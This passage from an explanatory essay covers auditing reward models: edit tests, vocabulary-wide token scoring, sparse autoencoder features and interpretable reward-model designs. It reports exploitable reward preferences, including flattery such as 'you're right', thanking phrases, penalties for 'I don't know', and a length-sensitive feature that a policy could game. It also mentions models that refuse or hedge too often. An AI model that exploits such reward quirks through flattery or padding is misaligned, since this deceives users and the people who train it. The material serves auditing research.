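Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted pairs mattered more on a second test of bias, where they raised FsfairX's accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 2.5 for ordinary data. General accuracy changed by less than two points. Knowing a reward model's faults therefore helped to correct them, but on RewardHackBench this explains only part of the difference between the first and last columns.

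An auditor can use the same edits to test a model's explanation of its own verdict. If a reward model writes a critique that gives the date as its reason for rejecting the long Berlin Wall answer, the auditor can correct 1963 to 1961 and run the model again. The verdict may stay the same for other good reasons, so it is better to check the score too, or to repeat the test on many answers.

### Searching for what nobody thought to test

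Edits can test a guess about what a reward model rewards, but the model may also reward things no one would guess. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contained between about 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, which are words and word fragments.

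Two models from the same developer scored words very differently. One ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and words for violence at the bottom, while the other ranked "freedom" highly and fragments of computer code lowest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalize the words themselves because they appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. One-word answers are unusual, and a low score for a word on its own doesn't show how a model would treat it in a paragraph. The test is still an easy way to find associations that developers should look into.

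People can also search inside a reward model with sparse autoencoders. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*) trained them on six layers of a reward model with 7 billion parameters and found 32,000 features in each layer. They then switched off individual features and measured how the score changed. Switching off a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.8 to 6.0, so the model had been penalizing the phrase.

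Other features revealed simple ways to raise a score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and telling the user "you're right" and "I'm wrong" raised it more. The model also gave lower scores to answers with web addresses. A reader of the post found 940 comparisons in the training data in which only the rejected answer had a web address, and 199 in which only the preferred answer did. This imbalance probably explains the lower scores, and it shows what an auditor can learn by checking the model and the data together.

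Switching off the features for web addresses, repeated text or agreeing with the user never fully removed the difference in reward, so part of the score remained unexplained. Riggs and Brinkmann also studied a weak model, and only the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score differences. Another reader asked whether the method worked better than the usual practice of looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they share and testing the guess. The reply was that features can reveal when an edit has accidentally changed something else, such as punctuation, but the post doesn't directly compare the two methods. For now, an auditor should probably treat such features as leads to test.

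### Inspect it afterward, or make it readable?

All these methods are attempts to explain an opaque reward model after it has been trained. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against doing this for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which. Rudin wanted people to build readable models from the start, and did not accept that such models must be less accurate. If many different models fit the data about equally well, as Breiman found, there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

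The failures in He and colleagues' tests support Rudin's first point. The second point is harder to apply to reward models. One of Rudin's main examples was predicting rearrest from a person's age and criminal record, which people already understand. A reward model's input is free text, so someone has to find readable features in it before building a readable model.

Those who prefer to inspect an accurate model afterward can point to the accuracy lost by using the features Movva and colleagues found. These features lost about a third of a reward model's improvement over guessing, and 70% of it on Anthropic's data. Findeis and colleagues also concede that an opaque model may be preferable when accuracy is critical. If those losses carried over to training, developers would understand the score a policy was optimizing, but the score would often be wrong.

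Newer designs try to avoid this loss by taking their features from the language model's internal activity. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues place a sparse autoencoder inside the reward model and compute the score from the autoencoder's features. Developers can then trace a score to particular features and adjust the preferences it reflects. They report that the model outperforms standard reward models in alignment tasks. *SparseRM* also scores answers along directions found by an autoencoder, and is designed to need less preference data and computing power.

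If the better performance holds up, it would answer the objection about accuracy, but some scores could still be hard to understand. When Riggs and Brinkmann explained a finished model, part of the score remained unexplained. A model that computes its score from the features avoids this problem, but the features' names can still be wrong. A feature labeled "historical background" might also respond to length, and a policy could exploit it by writing longer answers. Movva and colleagues had to discard more than a third of their features because no description fit well enough. Developers of a readable reward model would still need to edit answers to check that each feature responds to what its name suggests.

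Readable features do have a practical advantage when people disagree. On average, Community Alignment raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues adjusted the weight on this formatting feature for each rater and left politically sensitive features alone, which improved prediction by about one point of AUC after 16 conversations. Users can also correct such weights themselves, as in experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues. It would be hard to adapt an opaque model to someone's taste in formatting and be sure that it hadn't also adapted to their politics.

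### Deciding what to do with the results

An auditor who finds a preference still has to judge whether a reward model should have it. Movva and colleagues treated Arena voters' dislike of refusals as a fault and reversed the votes. Few people would object to this for toxic requests, but a developer who thought chatbots refuse too often might keep some of those votes. Findeis and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in the preference for answers that take a definite stance. That preference could be a weakness for confident prose or a reasonable reaction to models that hedge too much.

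He and colleagues used disagreement with human choices to help separate faults from legitimate preferences. This works when the reward model has mispredicted its raters, but it misses mistakes the model and raters share. If most raters chose the long Berlin Wall answer without noticing the date, and the reward model also prefers it, the comparison is discarded before anyone can examine why the model prefers that answer.

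Raters in different datasets sometimes have opposite preferences. When one answer put neutrality ahead of information, raters chose it 58% of the time in PRISM and 41% of the time on Arena. A developer who trains one reward model on both datasets has to decide which group to follow, and on which questions.
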